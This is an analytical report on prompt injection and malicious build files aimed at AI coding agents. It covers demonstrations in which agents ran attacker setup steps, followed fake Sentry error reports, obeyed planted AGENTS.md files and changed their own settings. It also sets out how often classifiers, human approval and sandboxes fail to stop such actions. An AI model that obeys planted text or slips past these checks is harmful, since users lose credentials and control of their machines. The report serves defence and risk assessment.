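The expected number of compromises is ten in every row. In the bottom row, however, 999 of 1,000 malicious packages do no harm through the text route, and one compromises everybody who uses it. A defender who had seen only the harmless ones would have no warning. The average holds only if attackers don't know which packages will work. An attacker who could find out in advance would publish only those, and the 0.1% rate would no longer apply.

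Using several different models makes failures less correlated, but perhaps not by much. The 44 sampled attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models, depending on the model. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. Attacks transferred much less well in the other direction, and none that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. Using two models therefore protects an organisation better against crude attacks than against the best ones.

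### Where the variation comes from

The same agent can treat the same file differently for at least five reasons.

- Sampling. Chance alone can send two runs in different directions. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) cites earlier research in which models alternated between refusing and obeying the same harmful request as the random seed and sampling settings changed.
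- Surrounding context. The agent may have read other files first, or may have a standing rule against running scripts, as in one test by Day and colleagues.
- The user's wording. This had a modest effect in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues.
- Model updates. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, so a user who tested Fable 5.1 in October may now have a different model. Default settings can change too, as happened in Gray Swan's mislabelled runs.
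- Fallback. The model that answers may not be the one the user chose.

Anthropic's two cards show the effect of fallback. In July, without fallback, the older attacker succeeded in 0.56% of its attempts against Opus 5 and broke 13 of the 40 coding scenarios. In September, with fallback, it succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts and broke 27 scenarios. Sonnet 5, which had no fallbacks, stayed at 0.3% and seven scenarios, so the attacker probably had not become stronger.

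The July card also helps explain why Fable 5's published coding rate rose from 0.41% in June to 9.70% in September. It lists rates with probes of 0.41% for Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, and 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Without probes, Opus 4.8's rate was 7.03%. The September figure was measured without probes, but the June figures were very probably measured with them, because they match the July card's rates with probes. If so, fallback to Opus 4.8 accounts for most of the increase.

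Researchers have begun to measure variation between runs, though mostly in settings other than package installation. The largest study, *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), ran four models 100 times each with the same prompt, harness and target. The agents were acting as attackers, so the study didn't measure resistance to injection, but it shows how much an agent's behaviour can vary under identical conditions. Some behaviours were consistent from run to run, but one tactic appeared in 57% of runs with one model, 49% with another and none with the other two.

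Overall rates can stay fairly steady even when individual results change. *The Same Zero* repeated some of its tests three times, and the rate at which models complied with injections had a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) also used three repeats and found standard deviations from 0 to 11.5 points in the attack success rate. It attributes the differences entirely to variation in the simulated attacker's dialogue. Because each condition was small, a few changed outcomes can produce the larger deviations. For example, GPT-5.4's average of 13.3% with a deviation of 5.8 points is what three runs of 10%, 10% and 20% would give, which is a difference of one task in a set of ten.

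Three repeats can show whether an average is stable, but they are too few to detect rare failures. After three runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level used in the rule of three.

### Why a clean trial run does not certify a file

A user might test a package by having an agent install it once in a disposable environment, then repeat the installation on a real machine if nothing bad happens. This can catch a package whose code always misbehaves, but it is a poor test for injected text. If a file fools the agent in 10% of runs, a single trial will look clean 90% of the time, and five trials will all look clean 59% of the time. Ruling out a 10% failure rate with 95% confidence would take 29 clean trials, and the result would apply only to the same model, request and context.

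The user may also misjudge what happened in the trial. The agent might not have opened the file, or might have noticed malicious text and ignored it without comment, as most models did in CodeIPI. The attack might even have worked. In most of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final message gave no sign of it, and participants still produced 8,648 successes. A user who reads only that message can't tell such a run from a clean one. The full record of tool calls is more reliable but often too long to check by hand.

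Setting an agent's temperature to zero makes its behaviour more repeatable without making it safer. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at zero the software always picks the most probable token. Suppose there are ten malicious files and that a single token choice decides whether the agent obeys each one. If nine of them have a 5% chance of success and one has a 60% chance, the average is 10.5%. At zero temperature, the agent would always resist the nine and always obey the tenth, which barely lowers the average, to 10%. However, the tenth file would then compromise every agent that reads it in the same context.

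Repeating a trial at zero temperature adds little information because the runs come out the same. A small change in the context, such as a different error message, can still change whether the model follows the injected instruction, so a model that resists the injection on the test machine may follow it on a real one.

Lowering the temperature does not make long runs identical in practice. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI tools for penetration testing, describes two customers who scanned unchanged code twice with the same model version and got different numbers of findings. If each sampled decision repeats with probability at most κ, two runs of L decisions match completely with probability at most κ to the power L. With κ at 99%, that limit is 37% for 100 decisions and less than 1% for 500. The study therefore recommends using fixed rules instead of the model for decisions where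 possible, which reduces L. A rule that limits which packages the agent may fetch during an installation would apply in the same way on every run, including those in which injected text has fooled the model.

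## Researchers' demonstrations on products in use

Security researchers who demonstrate an attack on a commercial product rarely give a failure rate, which is needed to estimate the risk over many runs. Three demonstrations from the summer of 2026 involved Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. In one, an agent followed a project's setup instructions and gave an attacker control of the user's account. In another, a project's code ran before the user had typed a request. In the third, agents ran a stranger's command that reached them through an error-reporting service. None of these attacks depended on text that openly told the model to disobey its user.

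### What a demonstration proves

A single successful demonstration proves that a failure is possible in a particular product, version and configuration. It tests the whole product, including the permissions and connections to other services that experiments often simplify.

A demonstration is much weaker evidence of how often the failure happens than of whether it can happen. The researchers choose the project, the request and the settings, and they can publish the run that worked. If they tried once and succeeded, the success rate is probably at least 5%, using the same 95% confidence level as the rule of three. If they tried 100 times and report only that the attack worked, the rate could be as low as 0.05%. Readers often don't know how many attempts there were.

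This uncertainty matters less when the attack doesn't depend on a model's decision. Unlike a model, ordinary software usually does the same thing given the same files and settings, so one successful demonstration is good evidence that the attack works wherever people use that version and configuration.

All three research groups sell security products, which is a reason to be careful with their claims that existing defences can't detect their attacks, though not a reason to doubt that the attacks worked.

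### A setup step that ran outside code

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code on an ordinary-looking repository by 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that pays researchers for finding security flaws in AI systems. The developer asked the agent to get the project running. Claude Code read the setup notes, installed the required packages and tried to use the program, which stopped with an error. The error message recommended a setup step that was also in the notes, so Claude Code ran it. That step fetched code from outside the repository and ran it, giving the attacker control of the developer's account and access to the passwords and keys stored there. The developer saw only routine setup messages.

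The setup notes and the error message used in the attack were in plain view and looked like those of many legitimate projects. Neither contained an instruction to ignore the user or keep a secret. The harmful step appeared to serve the user's request, so the instruction hierarchy gave the model no reason to reject it. Some accounts make the attack sound more like a conventional prompt injection than it was. For example, an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) attributes it to "hidden prompts".

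The model's mistake was to run the step without finding out what it would do. The repository contained a script that would run whatever an outside source sent back. Anyone who opened the script, including the agent, could have seen that it was dangerous without knowing what code it would receive. Hall and Engelbrecht argue that no scanner or human reviewer could have caught the attack because the harmful code was never in the repository, but this is true only of the final code.

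The user also contributed by letting an agent set up a stranger's project on a machine that held valuable credentials, and Claude Code contributed by not showing the user what the setup step would run. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show this, including the contents of any scripts and anything those scripts fetch. Showing the scripts would help, but showing the fetched code is less reliable because the attacker can change it between fetches without changing the repository. For the same reason, a harmless trial run does not guarantee that the next installation will be safe.

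The attacker needed only a public repository and a developer willing to have Claude Code set it up. A link in a job advertisement or a tutorial could be enough to reach such a developer.

The researchers' report doesn't include a response from Anthropic or mention a fix, and neither does the coverage in SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* or Tom's Hardware's *AI coding agents can be tricked into installing malware*. Hall and Engelbrecht don't give the model version, the permission settings or the number of attempts. They write that nobody had to approve a suspicious command, which could mean either that Claude Code didn't ask for approval or that the command it asked about looked harmless.

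It is unclear whether the attack still works. According to Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026), auto mode became Claude Code's default about six weeks after the demonstration, so the June result doesn't cover the current default. However, auto mode's classifier would have the same difficulty as the model in recognizing the attack, because the command looks like routine setup.

Tom's Hardware claims that almost every agent is susceptible, but a test of one product can't establish that. The closest available rate comes from Zhu and colleagues, whose planted code succeeded in about a quarter of installation runs with Codex, a different agent. Their test also differed in that the harmful code was in the project itself, where the agent could read it.

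### Code that runs before the first prompt

When a user opens an unfamiliar project, Codex and Claude Code first ask whether to trust it. Agreeing could be enough to run the project's code, according to *Before the first prompt* (August 2026) by Datadog Security Labs, part of a company that makes monitoring software.

The attacks exploited different weaknesses in the two products. A project's configuration can make Codex start a helper program that connects the agent to other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Codex started a helper supplied by the project as soon as the user trusted the project. Claude Code runs some standard development tools at startup, and the project's settings could make it run a substitute supplied by the project instead. Neither attack needed a response from the model or the user's approval of a command.

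The harness ran the code before the model received a request, so the model's resistance to prompt injection made no difference. The demonstration is also better evidence than 0DIN's of how often the attack works, because it did not depend on a model making a bad decision.

The user's decision to trust the project let the code run, but few users could make that decision well. A harmful setting can be in any of several configuration files, and Datadog Security Labs calls deciding which repositories to trust "hard (impossible)". A user might also think that trusting a project only lets the agent read and edit its files. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's machine, only a plausible reason for the user to open the project, such as a take-home test for a job, which criminals already use as a pretext.

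The security company Adversa AI had already published similar findings in May under the name TrustFall, covering Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* reports that the trust dialog had "yes" selected by default in most cases, so pressing Enter was enough to grant trust. Adversa AI also criticised a change that removed the dialog's mention of code execution.

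Anthropic declined to treat TrustFall as a vulnerability because it fell outside the company's threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to withstand. VentureBeat concluded that Anthropic regards the user's trust decision as the security boundary. In February, *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) described other flaws, which let malicious project settings run commands and steal login keys. Anthropic did work with the researchers on those flaws, which received entries in the public register of vulnerabilities.

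Anthropic's position on TrustFall is reasonable if users understand that trusting a project means letting it run code, the same risk developers accept whenever they run a stranger's build script. The position is hard to defend if the dialog doesn't make this clear.

OpenAI had already restricted hooks in Codex before Datadog Security Labs' report. Hooks are commands that a project can set to run automatically at certain points in a session. Over several versions, Codex stopped loading hooks from untrusted projects and began skipping each new or changed hook until the user had reviewed it. This review covers the hook's definition but not the contents of any script it starts. Codex had no separate review for the helper programs, and Datadog doesn't report a fix for them.

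Later in August, Anthropic restricted the environment settings that a project can supply to Claude Code, in versions 2.1.250 and 2.1.251, according to *Claude Code v2.1.250 to v2.1.251 Key Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026). Anthropic's changelog also lists a change to how Claude Code finds the programs it starts on Windows. Neither source connects these changes to Datadog's findings, but they affect the same part of the product, so the published attack on Claude Code may no longer work, though variations of it might. Datadog Security Labs warns that a list of forbidden settings will always be incomplete, because any program can treat a setting as something to execute.

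### Instructions in an error report

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes "agentjacking", in which the hostile text came from Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. A cautious user could have avoided the attacks in 0DIN's and Datadog's demonstrations by refusing to open the repository, but that precaution would not have helped here because the developers were working on their own projects.

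Websites that use Sentry publish a key that lets visitors' browsers send error reports. Anyone can use that key to submit a fake report. Tenet Security submitted reports that contained a false remedy, formatted like Sentry's own advice. When developers asked their agents to fix outstanding errors, the agents retrieved the reports through MCP and followed the remedy, which installed a test package that Tenet controlled. An attacker would need the public key and a developer who uses an agent to deal with Sentry errors, but no password or access to the company's systems.

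The model was wrong to accept a fix without checking who had written it. The products made that mistake easier by presenting a stranger's text in the same form as Sentry's guidance. OpenClaw had a similar fault when it gave group-chat messages from strangers the same role label as messages from the agent's owner. The user's decision was ordinary, since the connection to Sentry is meant for fixing reported errors.

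Muncaster (2026) reports in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that Tenet's attack succeeded 85% of the time across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. McCauley and colleagues had found that such instructions help on average but not for every model. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes the 85% as a result from controlled tests, but neither article gives the number of attempts or a separate rate for each agent.

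Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with exposed keys that would accept fake reports, though some of them may not connect a coding agent to Sentry. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that agents at more than 100 organisations ran the test package. This is a better indication of real exposure, and it shows that the attack worked with settings the companies had chosen themselves. The failure rate can't be calculated from this figure, because the coverage doesn't include how many other agents read a fake report and ignored it.

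Sentry acknowledged the problem after Tenet reported it on June 3, but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible" (quoted in The Next Web). It added a filter for the text in Tenet's demonstration, which an attacker could avoid by using different text. The problem is hard for Sentry to fix because its service has to accept reports from browsers it doesn't control, and a legitimate report can contain almost any text. Tenet released a free tool to make Claude Code and Cursor more resistant, but the published accounts mention no change by the companies that make the agents.

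Tenet's later work suggests that the general problem remained after Sentry added its filter. In August, Tenet demonstrated related attacks through Sentry, Cloudflare and Datadog's monitoring service, as SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports. Sentry's own AI agent adopted a fake fix and passed it to a coding agent, which trusted it. In the Cloudflare attack, a firewall blocked a malicious request but copied its text into a log. When an analyst asked Claude Code to review the log, Claude Code followed the instructions in that text and redirected the organisation's web address to the attacker.

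The Cloudflare attack worked "9 times out of 10" against Claude Code. If that means ten attempts, the true success rate could be from about 55% to nearly 100%. Even 55% is far above Fable 5.1's result on the Gray Swan benchmark, but the two results are not directly comparable because SecurityWeek does not name the model that Claude Code was running and Tenet designed its attack for this one situation. For at least one of the August attacks, Tenet also had an AI agent revise the text whenever the target refused, as an adaptive attacker would.

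When a package fails to build, a coding agent may follow a stranger's advice from a bug tracker or monitoring service, even if the user has checked every build file. A defence that inspects only the repository's files would miss that advice.

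## Recorded attacks on package build files and coding agents

In June 2026, attackers altered more than 1,900 build recipes in the Arch User Repository (AUR) to steal credentials. The malicious code did not rely on prompt injection and could run for anyone who built an affected package, with or without a coding agent. Attackers have also used prompt injection in real attacks, but in fewer of the recorded cases, and mostly to get into places where they could not run code directly.

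| Case (2026) | What the attackers planted or changed | Did a model obey planted text? |
|---|---|---|
| Cline, January–February | The title of a bug report, then a release of the Cline coding agent | Yes, in the theft of a publishing token. On users' machines, code simply ran. |
| Miasma, May–June | npm packages and configuration files for coding tools | Mostly unnecessary, because tools ran the code automatically. One file gave instructions to Cursor's model. |
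| AUR, June–August | Build recipes of abandoned packages | No. Code simply ran. |
| Forever Security's customer, October | An agent instruction file in a Downloads folder | Yes, according to the company, whose product blocked the installation. |

### The AUR campaign of June 2026

When a maintainer abandons an AUR package, another user can adopt it, and the package keeps its name, history and existing users. Sonatype's *Atomic Arch* (2026) describes how attackers adopted such packages and changed their recipes to also fetch atomic-lockfile, a malicious npm package, during installation. That package started a program designed to collect login keys, browser cookies and data from messaging apps. The attackers did not change the original software, so a user who checked only that software would have found nothing wrong.

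The changes were easy to overlook. Coughlan (2026) notes in *Atomic Arch* that the malicious package had a version number and folder structure that suggested a long history, and that the recipes installed it alongside two popular, harmless packages. The attackers also forged the record of who had made the changes to make a long-standing maintainer seem responsible. An Arch volunteer later confirmed that nobody had broken into that maintainer's account (The Hacker News, 2026).

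Coughlan dates the first malicious changes to June 9, two days before the public discovery. The first phase affected more than 400 packages. On June 12 the attackers switched to a different installer and a different malicious package, which evaded searches for the first one, and the count rose above 1,500. That day Jonathan (2026), writing for Arch on its mailing list, announced that the team had deleted all the malicious changes it knew of and linked to a list of "many (but not all)" of the affected packages. A third phase began the next day, with the installation command disguised. Arch's list eventually named 1,937 packages. The attackers had adopted about 400 of them after Arch restricted new accounts, presumably using accounts they already had.

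The AUR held 107,405 packages at the time, according to Linuxiac's *Arch Linux Blocks New AUR Registrations Amid Malware Cleanup*, so the attackers altered about 1.8% of them. That figure counts package recipes and doesn't show how many machines were infected. Some abandoned packages may have had few users, and the malicious package in the third phase lacked the file it was supposed to run. But many affected packages were dependencies of packages still in use, so people could have installed one without asking for it.

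Some of the altered recipes had the malicious command in the install script, which pacman runs with administrator rights, so the malware could hide its files and processes from the usual system tools. Sonatype advises treating any affected machine as compromised, because removing the package may not remove the malware.

Neither Sonatype nor Coughlan describes any text meant to influence a model. Resistance to prompt injection would not have protected an agent that built one of these packages, because the attack only required the agent to do what its user asked.

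An agent might still have noticed the malicious code. Arch Linux's *Active AUR malicious packages incident* urged users to review every change to a PKGBUILD or install script, and an agent can do that too. A command that installs JavaScript packages looks odd in the recipe for a program that doesn't use JavaScript. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Codex warned the user about planted code in about a third of installation runs, but the AUR attackers had done more to make their change look ordinary. The agent would also have had to read the recipe of every AUR dependency, since the package the user named could be clean.

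npm's July release would have helped against this attack, because atomic-lockfile relied on an install script that npm now skips by default. It doesn't help when a recipe runs a malicious program without going through npm.

### The second campaign and Arch's response

Arch made small changes when it reopened AUR registrations on July 13. In *AUR opět s malware, zákaz adopce balíčků*, Fikar judges these changes ineffective. A new wave of attacks began on July 29 with the package openconnect-sso, according to the Russian-language report *Arch Linux вновь атакуют через AUR, а проект покинул разработчик Foxboron* (2026). Attackers again adopted abandoned packages, and this time they added malicious files and commands to the recipes.

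Arch disabled adoption the next day. Open Source For You counted this as the third AUR security breach since June and reported at least 27 compromised packages. ThreatCluster's *Arch Linux Freezes AUR Adoption Amid Malware Surge* (2026), an automated digest of news reports, mentions estimates of more than 200. The June count had risen quickly after the first reports, so 27 may be too low, but the estimates above 200 have weaker support.

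Disabling adoption removed the step that both campaigns depended on. Linuxiac's *Arch Linux Disables AUR Package Adoption Amid Malicious Takeovers* reports that users could still install and update packages. Arch also reduced the time before a package counts as orphaned from 90 days to 30. According to Linux Adictos' *Arch Linux strengthens AUR security with new restrictions*, this was meant to let legitimate maintainers take over abandoned packages sooner, under stricter review. The shorter period will also make more packages available for adoption, so its effect on security depends on how good the review is.

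By October, attackers were also uploading new packages with names close to those of yay and paru, two popular tools for installing AUR software, according to *Fake Arch Linux AUR packages exploit typos to run malware* (Markovic, 2026). A ban on adopting existing packages could not prevent this attack.

Attackers were also hijacking AUR packages before coding agents existed. The Next Web's *Attackers hijacked over 1,500 Arch Linux packages to steal developers’ secrets* reports that someone took over an abandoned PDF viewer in almost the same way in 2018. Agents add to the number of installations that happen without a person reading the build file.

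### Cline and the title of a bug report

In the Cline case, a model did follow planted instructions, but it was not running on the machines of the people who installed the altered software. Cline is a coding agent whose developers used an AI system to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. According to the reconstruction in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), an attacker put instructions in the title of a report, which led to the theft of credentials for publishing Cline on npm. The theft took place on January 27.

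Three weeks later, on February 17, the attacker used a stolen token to publish an altered release. Cline's *Post-mortem* says the only change from the previous release was an added install script, which put OpenClaw, the general-purpose agent that Zhao and colleagues tested, on the user's machine. Cline replaced the release and revoked the token about eight hours after the attacker published it.

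There were about 4,000 downloads in that time. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats a headline from another site that counts each download as a separate developer's machine. That count is probably too high, since automated systems also download packages and one machine can download a package more than once. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so the damage was small compared with what the same access would have allowed.

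The attacker's identity and motive are uncertain. According to the reconstruction, the evidence is consistent with a security researcher's demonstration. Adnan Khan, who had discovered the weakness, said in a statement quoted by the AI Incident Database that he tested it on a copy of Cline's repository, not on the original. His test showed that the injection could work, which makes the reconstruction more credible.

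This attack used the text route first and the code route second. Anyone could file a bug report with Cline, but that did not normally let a stranger run anything on Cline's systems. In this case it did, because a model read the report's title. The install script then ran for everyone who installed the release.

### Miasma and files that tools run automatically

Miasma is a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself. It spreads by using stolen credentials to alter more packages and repositories. Hive Security connects it to the earlier Mini Shai-Hulud attacks. On May 19, one wave of those attacks compromised 323 npm packages and also used settings that make Claude Code and the editor VS Code run commands automatically.

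SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes two ways the worm spread on June 3. It published 57 malicious npm packages in more than 286 versions, with the trigger hidden in a build file for native code, where scanners looking for ordinary install scripts would miss it. The worm also changed GitHub repositories directly. In one repository, a change described as a dependency update instead added a malicious program and configured five developer tools to start it.

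In most of these tools, as in Datadog Security Labs' later demonstration, the harness or editor ran the program because of a project setting, and the model had no opportunity to refuse.

According to Forkast, the worm planted configuration files for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code in Microsoft's durabletask repository, but for Cursor it planted a rule file with instructions for the model. Cursor was set to load this file in every session. All of these files led to the same credential-stealing program, so its presence on a machine doesn't show whether a model obeyed the rule file or a tool started the program automatically.

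GitHub disabled 73 repositories belonging to four Microsoft organisations on June 5 in response to the Miasma worm, according to the blog post *The Miasma Worm Targets Codex CLI* (2026), and someone published the worm's source code four days later. The number of disabled repositories does not measure how many developers were infected. The post lists Codex among fifteen targets, but this does not establish that any Codex user lost credentials.

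### An instruction file in a Downloads folder

The case closest to an ordinary prompt injection against a coding agent came to light in October. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reports that the company's product stopped an agent on a customer's machine from installing function-color, an npm package that researchers had identified as malicious. The company traced the attempt to an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. The file looked like engineering notes and contained instructions for Codex to change its own settings, connect to a tool server chosen by the attacker and install the package.

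If this account is right, the model followed the file's instructions until the security product intervened. The incident is therefore good evidence of an attempted theft on a real user's machine, but not of a successful one. Some coverage blurs this distinction. The summary of *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) says that the planted file tricked Codex into installing malware, but that happened only when the researchers repeated the attack on an isolated machine.

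Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's machine. Forever Security's title says that attackers are dropping such files from the web, and its researchers built a web page that could do so without asking the user. The method is therefore possible, but the attacker may not have used it, since a file can reach a Downloads folder in other ways, such as when a user unpacks an archive there.

The researchers then measured how often agents followed such files. According to anoni.net's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), Codex ran the program specified in the file in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless substitute. The researchers wrote a similar CLAUDE.md themselves to test Claude Code. In about half of the tests, Claude Code followed it and changed its settings in a way that could expose the user's login token.

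These rates are far above the failure rates OpenAI and Anthropic have published for single injections in tool results. The main reason is probably that agent instruction files have extra authority. Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a folder it trusts, but it trusts the Downloads folder once the user has worked there.

Codex already makes users review new or changed hooks before it runs them, and a harness could treat new instruction files the same way. Forever Security therefore goes too far in arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because the agents work as designed.

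### How often attacks persuade a model

These reports cover attacks that somebody noticed, so they don't show what share of public packages or repositories contain injected text. Measuring that share would require scanning a large random sample and checking the results by hand, because a security tutorial may contain the same sentence as a real attack. Forever Security reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder and that about a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser. These figures measure exposure among one company's customers, not the number of attacks.

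Malicious code is easier to count than injected text. Once somebody had identified atomic-lockfile, defenders could search every AUR recipe for its name. Injected text can be phrased in many ways, and it may be in a bug report or an error log that no package scanner checks. An agent that ignores the text may do so without reporting it, as in most of the CodeIPI tests.

Forever Security found its case because the planted file named a package already known to be malicious. If the file had named a new malicious package, the product might have allowed the installation, and perhaps nobody would have looked for the instruction that caused it. Attacks that use text to make an agent install unknown code, or send data out with ordinary commands, are probably more likely to escape notice. A small number of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence that attempts are rare.

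It is also hard to establish afterwards that injected text caused an agent's action. A command history may show that an agent installed a package, but the agent could have been following injected text, carrying out a normal setup step or choosing the package on its own. The full session record is more useful because it shows what the model had read before it acted. If the same model version is still available, the best test is to repeat the session many times with and without the suspicious text. Forever Security's reproduction covers part of this test, showing that the original file usually produces the behaviour seen on the customer's machine.

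Some files are hard to classify even with good records. Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* points out that developer tools execute agent configuration files while models treat them as instructions. Skills, which are folders used to teach an agent a task, can likewise contain both written instructions and scripts, and ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* reports that attackers already exploit them. If a skill tells an agent to run a malicious script and the agent runs it, both the text and the code contributed to the attack.

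Attacks on users of coding agents often don't use prompt injection. Codexui-android, an npm tool for Codex with 29,000 weekly downloads, used ordinary code to send its users' login tokens to an attacker for about a month, according to The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads*. On October 29, a tampered Claude Code extension was on Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours, and its code ran as soon as the editor loaded it. Cursor estimated that it affected at most 5,000 users. Counting either case as a prompt injection because it involved an AI product would make prompt injection look more common than it is.

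Attackers who control a build file have a good reason to prefer code to text, because code works against people as well as agents and doesn't depend on which model reads it or how that model responds. Text is more useful to attackers who can submit words but not run programs, as with Cline's bug reports, or who need to get past a restriction on programs, as with a file in the Downloads folder.

The attackers in the AUR campaigns did not need to add text to persuade a coding agent, because the recipes already ran whatever code the attackers put in them. This could change as package managers block more code from running automatically. An attacker whose install script no longer runs by default might add text that encourages an agent to approve it, or that explains away a suspicious command when the agent checks the recipe.

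## Safeguards around the model

Injected text can reach a coding agent through a bug tracker as easily as through a build file, so nobody can keep all of it out of the agent's input. Other safeguards try to stop the harmful command or limit what the command can access. They differ in whether they block the text route, the code route or both.

| Safeguard | Text route | Code route | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
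| Detector on tool results | Catches some injected text | No effect | Missed attacks and false warnings |
| Classifier on commands | Blocks many actions the user didn't ask for | Little effect on a routine install command | Some blocked work |
| Human approval | Works if the user notices | Works if the user knows what the command will do | Interruptions and fatigue |
| Sandbox without credentials | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Setup, and software that fails inside it |
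| Package-manager limits | Little effect | Block some code, or give others time to find it | Broken installs and later updates |
| Separate model that reads build files | A misled reader gives a wrong verdict but runs nothing | Catches some malicious code | False alarms and a charge per scan |
| Data-flow control | Blocks or questions actions that untrusted text influenced | Limits where the code's effects can go | Unfinished tasks |

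### Auto mode's detector and classifier

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes checks on both what the model reads and what it does. A prompt injection probe scans each tool result before the model receives it. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe leaves it in place and adds a warning to treat it as suspect. The probe therefore helps only if the model follows the warning, which may be one reason its measured benefit varied so much between models.

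The classifier is a second language model that reviews the agent's actions before they happen. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations, so injected text in a README can't reach it directly and a misled agent can't persuade it to approve an action. If text in a file leads the agent to try to upload a list of passwords, the classifier only has to judge whether the user asked for that upload. But it can't check where a detail in a command came from, such as the name of a package to install.

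File reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier, while shell commands usually go through it. A fast first stage answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. They missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. They also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, with no attacker involved. Because there were only 52 of these cases, the true miss rate for them could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission.

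This weakness matters for package installation because a user who asks for a package has given permission to install it. The default rules block code from outside repositories but exempt packages that the project already lists as dependencies. The classifier also doesn't receive the text of a PKGBUILD that the agent has downloaded, so it has little basis for blocking a plain build command. Auto mode is mainly a defence against the text route, and even there it has difficulty detecting a harmful step disguised as setup.

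Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports two outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs made 720 injection attempts against each of three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But the average success rate without any safeguards was only 0.09%, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported getting past auto mode in most of his trials, though Willison (2026), who passed on the report, later agreed that the attack was not a classic prompt injection.

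### Human approval

Requiring approval can block both routes, since nothing runs until a person agrees. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw an approval request with a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment, with none of their own files or keys at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about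 to make auto mode the default. Neither point is likely to explain such a large gap.

Even a careful user may not be able to tell what a command will do. The command that builds an AUR package looks the same whether the recipe is safe or malicious. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) points out that even simple shell commands can have unpredictable effects. An approval request would be more useful if it listed the files the command would change and the servers it would contact.

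A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks disabled, and about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Comparing auto mode with an attentive reviewer therefore overstates the protection that manual approval gives in practice. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

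### Sandboxes and credentials

In a sandbox, the operating system refuses access to files and servers outside a fixed boundary, whatever caused the request, so the protection doesn't depend on anyone judging a command correctly. Anthropic says the dangers its sandbox limits include prompt injection, malicious dependencies and compromised build scripts.

A sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains. Without network limits, a program can send out any key it can read, and if its file access is unrestricted, it can tamper with the system and escape the sandbox. Sandboxing also reduces interruptions, cutting permission requests by 84% in Anthropic's internal use.

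Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that hid the theft of cloud credentials among routine steps. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repeats. Ranking instructions by source would not have helped, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the theft.

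How much a sandbox protects depends on its settings. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, according to Anthropic's documentation. When on, it covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not the agent's file tools, hooks or local MCP servers. Sandboxed commands can write only to the working directory and a few other places, and they need approval to contact a new server. But by default they can read most files on the computer, including those that contain credentials. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside, subject to the usual permission checks. Users can disable these retries.

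This sandbox also can't contain a whole AUR installation. The build can run inside it, but pacman needs administrator rights to install the package. To contain both steps, a user needs a separate system, such as a disposable virtual machine.

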